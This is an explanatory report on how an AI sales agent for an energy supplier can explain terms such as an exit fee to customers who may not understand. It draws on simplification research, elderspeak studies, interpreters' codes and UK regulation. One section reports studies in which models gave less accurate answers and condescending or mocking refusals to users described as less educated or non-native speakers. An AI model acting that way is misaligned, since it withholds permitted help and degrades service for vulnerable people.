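The agent should also correct mistakes outright. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a language model's reply to it. Most of the ways models pushed back didn't reliably convince people that the statement was wrong. The replies were often indirect or mixed the correction with agreement. A customer who wrongly thinks a call is about her meter will probably go on thinking so if the agent politely replies, "Meters are important, and I can also tell you about our tariffs."

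### What a careless simplification drops

A contract might describe the exit fee like this: "An early termination charge of £150 applies where the customer ends the fixed-term tariff within 12 months of the start date." The table gives two simpler versions that keep the facts, followed by three that don't.

| Version | Wording | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "If you leave this plan in the first 12 months, you pay a £150 exit fee. After that, you can leave without paying it." | Nothing she needs |
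| Very simple | "This plan is for one year. You can leave early. Leaving early costs £150. After one year, leaving is free." | The term "exit fee", which she may see on a bill |
| Careless | "There's a £150 fee with this plan." | When she would owe it |
| Careless | "The plan is for one year, but you can leave whenever you like." | The £150 |
| Careless | "You have to stay for a year." | Her right to leave |

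All three careless versions are easy to read, and a customer could repeat any of them perfectly. The first could make her think she has to pay £150 to join. The second would please a supplier that wants the sale. The third might put off someone who would save money even after paying the fee.

Simplifying a text can change its meaning even when the developer is trying to preserve it. Google's system had an automatic check for lost or distorted claims, and its developers refined the instructions over 824 rounds. Yet where one original text says that doctors increasingly recognise a certain lung disease, the simplified version says the disease is "becoming more common". The same passage had the biggest improvement in the trial, a gain of 38 points on one question. Readers can therefore do much better on the questions and still come away with a false belief that the questions don't cover.

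### Can a model keep to a reading level?

Telling a model to write simply doesn't reliably work. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026), models given a single instruction produced passages in the right range of US school grades only 21% to 32% of the time. The researchers then added a program that measured each text, had the model edit it, and measured it again. With this loop, 92.5% to 98.8% of texts reached the target, usually within two rounds of editing. The comparison isn't exact, since the models wrote new passages in one test and adapted existing ones in the other. The grade levels also come from readability formulas, so they don't show that people understood the texts any better.

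The same program rejected edits that lost too much content. It scored each edit as

*0.45E + 0.35N + 0.20K*,

where *E*, *N* and *K* are the shares of the original's names, numbers and keywords that survived. An edit generally needed at least 0.72 to pass, though some needed 0.85.

A pass mark of 0.72 would be too lenient for the exit fee. The sentence has two important numbers, 12 months and £150, and an edit that dropped only the £150 would score 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.825 and pass. "Pay £150 to join for 12 months" keeps both numbers but is false, and the program can't detect that kind of change. For terms that could cost the customer money, the supplier would do better to write the plain and very simple versions in advance, have a person approve them, and make the agent use them word for word.

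Keeping language at a chosen level throughout a conversation is harder. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) told four small open models to teach Spanish at beginner, intermediate or advanced level, with another copy of the same model playing the student. Over nine turns, the tutors' messages became longer and harder at every level, and the differences between levels shrank. A customer could therefore understand an agent's first messages but not its later explanation of the fee.

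Stronger control over an agent's wording can help. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025), six students of Japanese, most of them near beginner level, talked to a chatbot. They understood 39.4% of its replies when the researchers only instructed the model to keep to the students' level, and 83.3% when a second, smaller model steered its choice of words. The difference is large but comes from only 36 replies per method. The models in both conversation studies are now old, and current ones may drift less. A supplier can easily check by measuring the agent's last few turns as well as its first.

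### When simplifying becomes talking down

An agent can also simplify too much, or in the wrong way. Elderspeak is a style of speech, similar to baby talk, that people often use with older adults. It combines slow speech, short sentences and a high, singsong voice with words like "dear" and the use of "we" to mean "you". In the energy call, an agent using elderspeak might say, "Shall we have a little look at our new tariff, dear?"

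The psychologist Ellen Ryan and her colleagues described in 1986 how this style can reinforce itself. A speaker notices signs of old age, assumes the listener is less able, and talks down to her. The listener then has fewer chances to say anything interesting or show what she can do. She may begin to doubt herself and withdraw, which seems to confirm the speaker's assumption.

Experiments by Susan Kemper, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, support parts of this account. Young adults gave older adults directions on a map. The young adults used elderspeak even though the older adults never interrupted or asked for clarification. According to the University of Kansas' *Elderspeak*, which Kemper helped write, the older adults often found the right place but still worried that they had misunderstood. An agent that uses elderspeak makes self-reports even less reliable, because some customers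 will say they don't understand when they do.

In 1999, Kemper and Harden found that older listeners did better when speakers used fewer nested clauses and when they repeated or expanded on what they had said. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch brought no improvement, and listeners reported more trouble communicating. An agent can use this distinction between short sentences and simple ones. "The fee, which applies if you leave early, is £150" is short, but it has a clause in the middle that the listener must hold in mind. "You pay £150 if you leave early" avoids that.

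The evidence is mixed, particularly on slow speech. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and found conflicting results on comprehension, partly because researchers define elderspeak differently. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) cites studies in which slower speech helped and argues that the combination of features matters most. Simple sentences in a normal voice come across as help with the task, but in a singsong voice they suggest that the speaker thinks the listener is incompetent.

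García also suggests matching the change to the person. Healthy older adults know more words than younger ones but take longer to process them, so an agent should slow down a little and keep its normal vocabulary. People with dementia may also lose vocabulary, so they may need common words as well as a slower pace. This is plausible, but García presents it as a hypothesis for others to test.

The social harm is better established. García reports that elderspeak doubled the likelihood that people with dementia would resist care. Balsis and Carpenter, in *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, found that 188 observers thought less of both the person using elderspeak and the person receiving it. A daughter who overhears the call may think less of her mother as well as of the supplier.

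Nearly all of this research concerns human speakers, and there is little direct evidence on how language models talk to older people. A voice agent has an advantage over a nervous young carer, because its developer can set its pitch and pace. But a developer who asks for a "warm, caring" voice may get a singsong one. A text agent can still patronise people with words such as "dear", "we" and "just".

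### Switching language, writing it down and waiting

Someone who struggles with one language may need a reply in another, but a model may not give one. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two models conversations in which an invented bilingual user showed that they struggled with one language, then asked a question that mixed both. The models mostly chose their reply language based on the question's grammar. When the user was a native English speaker with limited Korean and asked a mainly Korean question, one of the models, EXAONE, replied mainly in English only 2% of the time.

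A Polish speaker who politely answers in English could keep getting English until she hangs up. The agent should ask which language she prefers, in both English and Polish if it has reason to think she speaks Polish. Asking is better than choosing for her. When Jang and colleagues asked 25 bilingual people to pick suitable replies, about 30% of their choices broke the researchers' rule about which language to use.

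Switching languages may make the answer worse. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models gave worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. Answers written in English and then translated into Hindi scored better than answers written in Hindi, so the difference was in the content. The agent should recheck the fee's amount and conditions after it switches.

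The agent also should not conclude from a fluent exchange that no switch is needed. For *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, Teng (2026) interviewed seven migrant women in Singapore who had tried a chatbot. Four could communicate with it in limited English, and some were surprised at how well it understood them, but one had trouble with the vocabulary in its replies. Modern models can make sense of very broken English, so a conversation can look successful even when the person doesn't understand the replies.

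Written terms should be brief and use the same words as the call, since a 12-page contract wouldn't help the person understand. They help less if she reads poorly, and sending them doesn't show that she has read them.

The agent should give the person more time, which can mean a few seconds or a few days. A voice agent that treats one second of silence as the end of a turn will interrupt people who are still thinking. It should wait longer after a question about money and say that there is no hurry. If a customer wants to think about an offer overnight, the agent should tell her whether it will still be open, and shouldn't invent a deadline.

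### Bringing in someone else

The trials of simplification can't show when an agent should involve another person, so the advice here rests mostly on reasoning. The agent should let the customer choose her own helper by asking "Would you like anyone to go through this with you?" rather than "Is your daughter there?", which assumes that she needs supervision. If somebody joins, the agent should keep speaking to the customer and check her understanding, because a helper may answer for her or have interests of their own.

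The helper also needs to know what is going on. Thongbue Wongbandue's family tried to stop his trip to New York but didn't know that his friend was a chatbot. A short written summary would help if it stated who is calling, that the caller is an AI, and what it is offering.

A human colleague can help if the customer is distressed, can't get used to talking to a machine, or needs someone with training or authority that the agent lacks. When handing over, the agent should tell the colleague what the customer wants, what it has explained and where the explanation failed, so that she doesn't have to start again.

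Language models may be good at writing such notes. *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee et al., 2026) examined older adults' requests for help with technology, which were often too long, incomplete, too detailed or too vague. Younger adults acting as helpers understood 93.7% of the requests when a model had rephrased them, more than they understood of the originals. The agent should read its version back to the customer before passing it on, because a clear note about the wrong problem would mislead the colleague.

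If none of this works, the agent should not go ahead with an agreement. Postponing makes sense only if another time is likely to be better, for example because an interpreter is available tomorrow. Otherwise, the agent should close the matter, record no agreement and tell her that nothing has changed: "You haven't signed up for anything. Your electricity carries on as it is."

Not completing the sale can also harm the customer. The tariff might have saved her £200 a year, and a supplier that turns away everyone who hesitates would keep its best prices for confident people. The customer should be able to get the same offer another way, such as from a human or by post.

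### When the flagged person gets a worse service

An agent that suspects a person won't understand may also give them worse information. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions, varying the users' education, English proficiency and country of origin. Some questions came from science exams and others tested common misconceptions. The correct answers were the same for everyone, so any difference in accuracy came from the biography.

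All three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) did worse on the misconception questions when the user was less educated or not a native English speaker, and worst when the user was both. Claude refused to answer users who were both almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography. The other two models refused far less often. Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time, including one that began "Well shucks". In another, it declined because the subject seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village, although it answered the same question for other users.

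The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves before asking a question. The models are also old. Later studies suggest that the refusals depended on the model and the situation, while differences in quality have been more persistent.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) described users with different reading levels to AI models. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 31% of medical research questions correctly for the lowest level and 41% for the highest. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% and 52%, but on very hard science questions it still scored about five points lower for the weakest readers. Some of those users sounded like children, which may have affected the answers.

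Other results are mixed. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals across eight groups that differed in age, gender and nationality, though the models' tone and hedging varied. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a test on drug safety, a medical version of Llama was more accurate for people with little education than for postgraduates.

How people write can affect the quality of the replies they get, even if they disclose nothing about themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced English versions of real requests for writing help that varied in fluency. They gave these to 34 open models and had another model grade the replies on a five-point scale. Each one-point drop in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, lowered the reply's grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points. For comparison, using a model ten times smaller lowered it by about 0.21. The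 effect of one weakness is small, but someone who writes poorly in several ways could get noticeably worse replies.

Labels and language can also have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. None of these studies tested a label such as "possible dementia", but a supplier who puts that note into an agent's instructions is giving the model the kind of explicit label that has changed answers before. An instruction such as "Explain one point at a time" carries less risk.

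Telling a model to act as an objective question-answering assistant may reduce the problem. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this on one test of short factual questions, the change in accuracy caused by irrelevant details about the user fell from 22% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, it fell only from 89% to 58%, so a supplier can't assume that the instruction will work on its own model.

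A safer design would settle the content before adapting the wording. The agent would first ignore any note about the customer's comprehension and work out which tariffs she can have, what they cost and which one suits her. It would then use the note to decide how to explain them. A customer who needs short sentences would hear about the same cheap tariff as one who doesn't.

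## What do interpreters do when one side does not follow?

Interpreters face this problem every working day. Suppose the energy supplier's salesperson is a human who speaks only English, the customer speaks only Polish, and an interpreter joins the call. The salesperson can't tell whether the customer's cheerful "yes, yes" answers his question, and the customer can't tell whether the Polish sentence about a fee is what the salesperson meant. Only the interpreter understands both of them, so she may be the only one who notices that the customer said "yes" without understanding the question.

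An interpreter's whole job is to help two people understand each other, not to sell them anything or give them advice. The people who write interpreters' codes have therefore had to decide when and how she should speak up about a misunderstanding.

### What the codes require

*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), defines accuracy, in roughly these words, as conveying everything without adding, leaving out or substituting anything, even if it seems irrelevant or rude. The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT, 2012) extends this to obvious lies, which the interpreter conveys just as the speaker told them.

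Impartiality means the interpreter takes no side, gives no advice and discloses any conflict of interest. AUSIT bars interpreters from voicing an opinion during an assignment, even when asked.

Confidentiality means that interpreters share what they learn only with the people involved, which in a hospital means the team treating the patient. As an exception, the California Healthcare Interpreting Association expects interpreters to pass on what they learn about suicidal intent or child abuse (CHIA, 2017). It also expects them to warn everyone at the start not to say anything they don't want interpreted.

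Transparency means that everyone knows who is speaking. Interpreters normally speak in the first person, so when a patient says "I'm dizzy" in Polish, the interpreter says "I'm dizzy" in English. If the interpreter wants to say something of her own, she has to announce it, or the doctor will think the patient said it.

If a doctor says "hypertension" and the interpreter gives the exact Polish term, the patient may still have no idea what is wrong with her. NCIHC lets the interpreter substitute a simpler explanation only if the patient's language has no equivalent term, but the interpreter may ask the doctor to put it more plainly. CHIA also lets the interpreter ask permission to change the level of language herself, so the doctor knows about the change in either case.

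### How an interpreter steps in

On the energy call, the salesperson explains the exit fee and the interpreter puts it into Polish. The customer answers, "Yes, yes, I'll pay it when the year is over." She seems to think that everyone pays the fee at the end. The American codes suggest roughly this sequence:

1. **Interpret the answer as it is.** The interpreter says in English, "Yes, yes, I'll pay it when the year is over." She doesn't shorten it to "yes" or correct it.
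2. **Give the two people a chance to notice.** Unless communication is seriously impaired, CHIA prefers interpreters to wait until someone asks for help. But suppose the salesperson hears only the "yes" and says, "Great, let's get you signed up."
3. **Interrupt, and say who is speaking.** CHIA suggests the third person, as in "The interpreter would like to say…"
4. **Tell both sides.** She says the same thing in Polish, so that the customer doesn't have to sit through a conversation about her that she can't follow.
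5. **Name the possible misunderstanding.** "The interpreter suspects there may be some confusion about when the exit fee is due." She says "suspects" because she could be wrong.
6. **Leave the explanation to the salesperson.** "Could you explain when a customer has to pay it?"
7. **Go back to interpreting.** She then listens to whether the customer's next answer fits.

Interpreters don't have to refer to themselves in the third person. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies a draft revision of the council's code, also accepts "Speaking as the interpreter, I…" Under the draft, interpreters should monitor the conversation for understanding and step in when a probable misunderstanding goes unaddressed, but let the two people resolve it themselves.

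It makes sense to leave the explanation to the salesperson because he knows the contract and the interpreter might get it wrong. He also learns that his explanation failed, which he wouldn't if she quietly repaired it in Polish. Because she names the fee as the source of confusion, nobody has to suggest that the customer is slow.

Sometimes the words are clear, but the problem is something neither person has mentioned. In one of NCIHC's examples, a doctor tells a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a medicine by mouth. The patient may understand the instruction but plan to wait until after sunset to follow it. The interpreter may point out the possible conflict, but she doesn't tell the patient what to do.

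### When may an interpreter take someone's side?

Pointing out a misunderstanding is different from advocacy, which means speaking up for one person's interests. The codes differ more on advocacy than on anything else here.

| Code | If the listener seems confused | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| NCIHC, 2005 | May ask the speaker to use plainer words, and alerts everyone to significant cultural misunderstandings | Allowed, to prevent serious harm or correct mistreatment |
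| CHIA | Watches for confusion, alerts both sides and names the confusing word | Optional for each interpreter, because of the skill and risk involved |
| AUSIT | Asks for an explanation if anything is unclear, and tells everyone she is doing so | Not while interpreting |
| NCIHC, draft | Monitors understanding and acts if nobody else does | Allowed during a conversation only against serious, imminent and avoidable harm |

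For advocacy during a conversation, the draft also requires that the evidence be objective and verifiable, and that the interpreter have already raised the problem with the person who could fix it. She should also consider whether the patient wants her help. In one scenario, a surgeon is extremely rude and the interpreter asks the patient whether she should say something. The patient replies that he wants an excellent surgeon and doesn't care about manners, so she doesn't raise it.

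Another scenario shows why complete transparency can be dangerous. An interpreter working by video suspects that someone listening in by phone is abusing the patient. The interpreter finds a reason for the clinician to move the screen out of the room, then explains the suspicion in private. The clinician is inclined to drop the matter because the patient always has this person on the phone, but the interpreter presses for a safe way to check, and the suspicion proves correct. An agent that hears someone prompting a customer faces a similar difficulty, because saying "I think somebody is telling you what to say" could make things worse for the customer.

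Everyone in a hospital is supposed to want the patient to get better, but the two sides in court want opposite outcomes, so an interpreter who helps a witness give a clearer answer may be helping one side win. AUSIT therefore has interpreters preserve hesitations, incoherence and unclear statements in court and in psychological testing. A judge may use these to decide whether to believe a witness, and a psychologist may be looking for incoherence.

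AUSIT also doesn't let interpreters testify about whether someone understood a message. They can vouch for their interpreting, but understanding "remains an issue for participants". This rule is sensible because even a fitting answer doesn't prove that someone understood.

### Conduit or participant?

These differences reflect an old argument about what an interpreter's role is. On the "conduit" view, the interpreter only converts words from one language into another, and everyone else can forget the interpreter is there. CHIA traces this view to the courts, where the ideal interpreter is noticed only as a voice. CHIA rejects the assumption that meaning passes intact from speaker to listener, because words and concepts don't match one to one across languages.

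Cecilia Wadensjö recorded Swedish-Russian conversations in clinics and with officials, and showed in 1998 that interpreters coordinate the conversation as well as translating it. For example, they ask for clarification or influence who speaks next. Claudia Angelelli observed medical interpreters in a California hospital and found that they also took an active part. In a survey she published in 2004, medical interpreters saw themselves as more visible than court and conference interpreters did.

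In research published in 2007, Elaine Hsieh found that some of the medical interpreters she studied acted almost as a second doctor. They asked patients their own questions, volunteered medical information, and edited what patients said to emphasise what seemed medically important. Asking extra questions may catch a symptom the doctor missed, but editing the answers may remove one without the doctor knowing.

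How interpreters behave in practice doesn't settle how they should behave. Both sides can rely on the conduit rule, but an interpreter who followed it strictly could not mention that a patient was not following. CHIA's compromise seems better because it lets the interpreter take part for limited purposes, provided she announces that she is doing so. *The California standards for healthcare interpreters* (Angelelli, Agger-Gupta and colleagues) describes how CHIA combined guidance on the interpreter's roles with a method for resolving ethical dilemmas.

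The argument continues within the profession. *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics* reports extensive debate over interpreters' role and autonomy when AUSIT revised its code. In the United States, NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes a move from strict rules towards judging each action by its likely outcome. The new version, *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*, was still labelled a draft in July 2026.

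Judging by outcomes may suit an experienced interpreter who can discuss hard cases with colleagues. Fixed rules look safer for an AI translator, because a hospital can check a transcript to see whether the system identified which remarks were its own, but would struggle to check whether its judgement about the best outcome was sound.

### What untrained interpreters get wrong

Many conversations have no trained interpreter. CHIA cites a 1997 survey of 495 primary care doctors around San Francisco, who had trained interpreters at 6% of their visits with patients who didn't speak English. Relatives interpreted at 36% of these visits, bilingual clinicians at 27% and untrained staff at 20%, and 11% had nobody to interpret. The figures are old, but relatives and bilingual receptionists are still asked to help.

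In 2003 the paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues published an analysis of 13 recorded visits to a children's clinic by Spanish-speaking families. They counted 396 interpreting errors, about 31 per visit, and just over half were omissions. Some of the interpreters were untrained, including an 11-year-old sibling. Of the untrained interpreters' errors, 77% could have affected the child's care, compared with 53% of the errors made by the hospital's own interpreters.

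Flores and his colleagues repeated the exercise with 57 emergency department visits and published the results in 2012. With untrained interpreters, 22% of errors could have affected care, compared with 12% for professionals and 20% when there was no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the share was 2%. Years of experience made no significant difference. These figures are shares of errors, so they don't show how many dangerous errors occurred per visit, but they are strong evidence that speaking two languages isn't enough to interpret safely.

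A relative can still help in other ways, but the supplier shouldn't rely on him to convey the exit fee. As a useful safeguard, the US federal health care rules in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* normally bar providers from relying on an unqualified adult to interpret. Outside emergencies, a provider can rely on an adult who came with the patient only if the patient asks for this in private, through a qualified interpreter, and the arrangement is appropriate. Providers can rely on children only in emergencies, until a qualified interpreter is available.

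An energy supplier doesn't have to follow these rules, but its agent could use the same idea. Before the customer's nephew joins the call, it could ask her in Polish whether she wants him to interpret, because she may find it hard to say no once he is listening.

### Can an AI translator follow these rules?

Most of the rules for interpreters suit an AI that only translates between two people. It can convey everything, refuse to give advice, and use a separate voice or text colour for its own remarks. In a text chat, it can alert both people to a possible misunderstanding in both languages at once.

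A fluent translation can be inaccurate if it hides the speaker's confusion. If a patient gives a rambling answer that contradicts itself, and an AI translator turns it into one neat English sentence, the doctor loses an important sign that something is wrong. AUSIT's rule for courts, which preserves hesitations and incoherence, would also be a good default for AI translators in clinics.

The system also has to notice a misunderstanding before it can point it out. In the dialogue tests described earlier, language models recognised only about a fifth of the unannounced contradictions. A translation system with a similar record would miss most misunderstandings, so a doctor should not take its silence as evidence that the patient has followed. The system also should not state in a summary that "the patient understood". AUSIT's code does not allow even human interpreters to testify to that.

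### When the agent represents one side

The rules fit less well when the agent works for one of the two people. The energy supplier's agent both composes and delivers the offer, so it has no salesperson to hand the explanation back to. When the customer says she'll pay the fee at the end of the year, the agent has to correct the mistake itself.

An AI agent acting for one side also can't be impartial or offer an interpreter's confidentiality. A customer who tells an interpreter "I'm hopeless with contracts" expects her not to use the remark, but telling the supplier's agent is the same as telling the supplier.

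Interpreters' openness about who employs them does apply to AI agents. In NCIHC's draft, interpreters whom an insurer hires for a workplace injury claim tell everyone that the insurer is paying them. AUSIT also requires interpreters who have a second job to make clear when they are interpreting and not to switch roles without notice.

An agent that sells a tariff and then offers to translate the terms is acting as both seller and interpreter. If the customer asks in Polish, "Is this a good deal?", an interpreter would pass the question to the salesperson. The agent would answer it as the seller, though the customer may by then think of it as her translator. The agent can speak Polish to her, but it should call itself the supplier's assistant in both languages, and an independent interpreter should handle anything she might later dispute. Interpreters' codes don't settle what the agent owes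 her when the supplier would profit from her mistake, because they assume the interpreter gains nothing from it.

### Current rules on AI interpreting

In the United States, health programmes subject to federal anti-discrimination law must have a qualified human translator review machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This rule was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026.

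Two recent legal changes affect related rules but don't repeal this one. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions in the same set of regulations, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026). On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed liability for unintentional discriminatory effects from its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports. The second change could still make it harder to challenge bad translation, since a clinic that uses a poor app rarely intends to discriminate.

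Despite the requirement for human review, a provider may use a machine translation while it looks for a translator if none can review the text in time, according to Family Voices' *Office for Civil Rights Letter on Civil Rights Language Access Requirements*. HHS describes machine translation as "text based", as Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* notes, so the requirement may not cover an AI that interprets speech. Nobody could review live interpretation before the patient heard it anyway. For speech, providers must offer a "qualified interpreter". That provision doesn't include the word "human", but a hospital that wanted to use software alone would have to show that the software met the same standards of accuracy, impartiality and confidentiality.

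Professional bodies have filled some of the gap with voluntary guidance. In 2024 the SAFE-AI Task Force, which has more than 50 active members, issued principles for AI interpreting in health care, law and education. The first principle is the autonomy of the people who rely on the interpreting. The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) also worked with a sign-language coalition to produce a toolkit that helps organisations decide when to use AI, when to combine it with people and when to keep a human interpreter. The Council of Europe has included AI in its guidelines on interpreting in courts.

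AUSIT (2025) says that providers who use AI must tell clients or users, so that they can accept it or ask for a human. The notice must be in a language the person understands and should be short: "A computer is translating. Would you prefer a person?"

The accuracy of machine translation varies a lot between languages. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions. It translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The translations could have caused significant harm in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Current systems are probably much better, but even small error rates add up over a whole document. If 2% of sentences are dangerous and the errors are independent, about one in nine six-sentence leaflets will contain at least one dangerous sentence. When interpreting speech,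 the system may also mishear the speaker.

The supplier can avoid most of the risk of mistranslating the exit fee by having a human translator approve a Polish version of its fixed wording.

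## What does the law ask of a business whose customer may not understand?

An energy supplier may gain a sale when a customer misunderstands an exit fee, while an interpreter gains nothing, so the supplier's duties to the customer come from the law rather than from a professional code. Regulators and courts look at how the business explained the offer and how it responded to any signs that the customer was having trouble. None of the legal systems discussed here has an outright ban on selling to someone who hasn't understood. Britain's rules for financial firms are the most detailed.

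### What British financial firms should do about signs of confusion

Firms don't have to adopt the specific suggestions in the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (FG21/1, 2021), but they must meet the binding principles behind them. The FCA may use the guidance in enforcement cases to judge whether a firm could have known that its conduct fell short. In July 2026 the FCA added a note that directs firms to a newer set of rules, the Consumer Duty, for its latest expectations.

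Under FG21/1, frontline staff should look out for signs much like those described earlier, as well as any mention of medication. If the signs are clear, staff should encourage the customer to explain what she needs. The FCA doesn't expect them to search for vulnerability, and it accepts that they may have to stop asking if she clearly doesn't want to talk about it. An agent that analysed every customer's voice for dementia would be doing much more than the guidance expects, and would also face the data protection limits described earlier.

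If a firm doubts that a customer can understand a product, it should assess whether to let her go ahead. It may sometimes contact a relative, even one with no formal authority, as long as it complies with data protection law. An agent should be cautious about contacting relatives, because it can't tell over the phone whether a relative is protecting the customer or pressuring her to sign.

In one of the FCA's examples of poor practice, a broker sold credit to an elderly woman in her own home. The lender knew she was vulnerable and phoned her before releasing the money. She changed her mind over several calls before agreeing, and the lender processed the loan. She turned out to have dementia, and the lender wrote off the loan after her daughter and a lawyer intervened. The lender had used the calls to confirm her decision, but agreeing after several changes of mind was stronger evidence that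 she was confused than that she consented.

In a better example, an investment company had a client who could not read or write and needed advice on his pension. Over several weeks, staff divided the decision into small choices, such as whether he wanted a larger pension or a smaller one with some cash, and he made each choice himself.

### What the Consumer Duty adds

The main requirements of the Consumer Duty have been binding since July 2023. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires a firm to communicate in a way that its intended customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make properly informed decisions. In a one-to-one conversation, the firm must, where appropriate, adapt what it says to the customer's needs. It must also ask whether she understands and has any further questions, particularly before she makes a decision. The rule covers phone calls and any "other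 interactive dialogue", so it presumably covers a conversation with an AI agent.

An agent could comply with the wording of this rule by asking "Do you understand?" on every call but, for the reasons given earlier, it would learn almost nothing about whether the customer understood.

The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* confirms that firms don't have to verify that each customer has understood. But if it becomes clear during a conversation that a customer needs more explanation, the FCA expects the firm to provide it in a way they are likely to understand. If the energy supplier were a bank, the customer asking "Is this about my meter?" should be enough to trigger that expectation.

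The FCA wants firms to ask better questions when they test their leaflets and scripts. For example, a firm could ask test customers "what was the cost of the product?" or have them explain the options. Nothing prevents an agent from doing the same with real customers, and a supplier that wants evidence that they understand should have its agent do so.

Under the guidance, a firm that runs trials to find out which message sells best should also test customers' understanding to an equivalent standard. If customers still can't follow the product, the firm may need to change it. In one example, a bank found that customers struggled with a savings account that had several interest rates, so it reduced the number of rates.

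The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) surveyed 38 firms about how they check that customers understand their communications. Several cited sales figures or a lack of complaints, which the FCA doesn't accept as reliable evidence. A smaller firm did better by phoning customers after the sale to ask about their monthly payments, the length of the agreement and what to do if they fell behind.

Another firm redrafted its communications until vulnerable customers could recall at least 80% of the key points. The firm set that target itself, and an agent's developer should be careful about copying it. An offer with five key points would meet the target even if every customer remembered the other four and forgot the exit fee.

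### Five duties when a borrower may lack capacity

The FCA's guidance on mental capacity, CONC 2.10, applies when a firm grants credit, significantly increases it or sets a credit limit. The signs it lists appeared earlier, but the guidance also sets out what the lender should do about them:

1. **Presume capacity.** The lender starts from the presumption described earlier, which a warning from someone who should know can also displace.
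2. **Help before concluding that she can't decide.** The lender should not treat her as lacking capacity until it has taken reasonable steps to help and they have failed. Those steps include avoiding jargon and trying a different format.
3. **Allow time.** It should consider giving her time to weigh up the explanation, and letting her put off the decision.
4. **Don't refuse unfairly.** A suspected limitation is not in itself a good reason to deny her credit.
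5. **Scrutinise the loan.** The lender should check carefully that she can afford it, without relying too heavily on what she tells it. It should also take particular care not to give her a loan that doesn't suit her needs, even if she can afford it.

The last two duties conflict, and the FCA tells lenders to balance the risk of unsustainable borrowing against the risk of denying credit unnecessarily. Suppose a man asks an AI agent for a £2,000 loan and can't explain the interest. The agent should explain it again more simply and offer to continue tomorrow. If he then understands it, the lender still has to look closely at his income and what he wants the money for, but it shouldn't reject him merely because he needed two explanations.

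A lender may refuse to lend if it reasonably believes the agreement would be void or the customer could later have it set aside. In English law, a contract made by someone who lacks capacity generally stands unless the other side knew, or ought to have known, about the incapacity. The UK Supreme Court restated this rule in *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014). A lender that lends despite clear signs that the customer lacks capacity therefore risks losing the contract as well as breaching the FCA's standards.

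The rules are stricter for debt collection. Under a binding rule in the FCA's *CONC 7.10 Treatment of customers with mental capacity limitations*, a firm must stop pursuing a debt if someone notifies it that the customer might not be able to make the relevant decisions. It must also stop if it "ought reasonably to be aware" that she can't, even if it hasn't noticed.

### The energy supplier and its AI agent

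These FCA rules don't bind energy suppliers. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has its own licence conditions, which require suppliers to try to identify customers in vulnerable situations and take those situations into account. A customer who agrees to a tariff by phone also normally has 14 days to cancel. That helps if she discovers the mistake in time, but a woman waiting for someone to look at her meter may not realise she has anything to cancel.

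General consumer law, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) helps enforce, also applies to suppliers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

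The CMA also advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions, and to train and test the agent so that it doesn't mislead people by what it says or leaves out. It recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's conversations, and that the business fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable customers.

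That is the only time the guidance mentions vulnerable customers. The CMA expects an agent to give people the information they need for an informed decision, but gives no advice on checking whether they understood it or on what to do if a customer seems lost. An agent could state the £150 fee accurately, hear the woman agree to a meter visit, and pass a review that looked only for false statements.

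The comparison with employees partly fills this gap. If it would be unfair for a salesman to ignore the question about the meter and take the "yes, yes" as an order, it should be just as unfair for an agent to do so. A supplier would do well to have reviewers look for cases where the agent ignored a customer's confusion, as well as for wrong prices.

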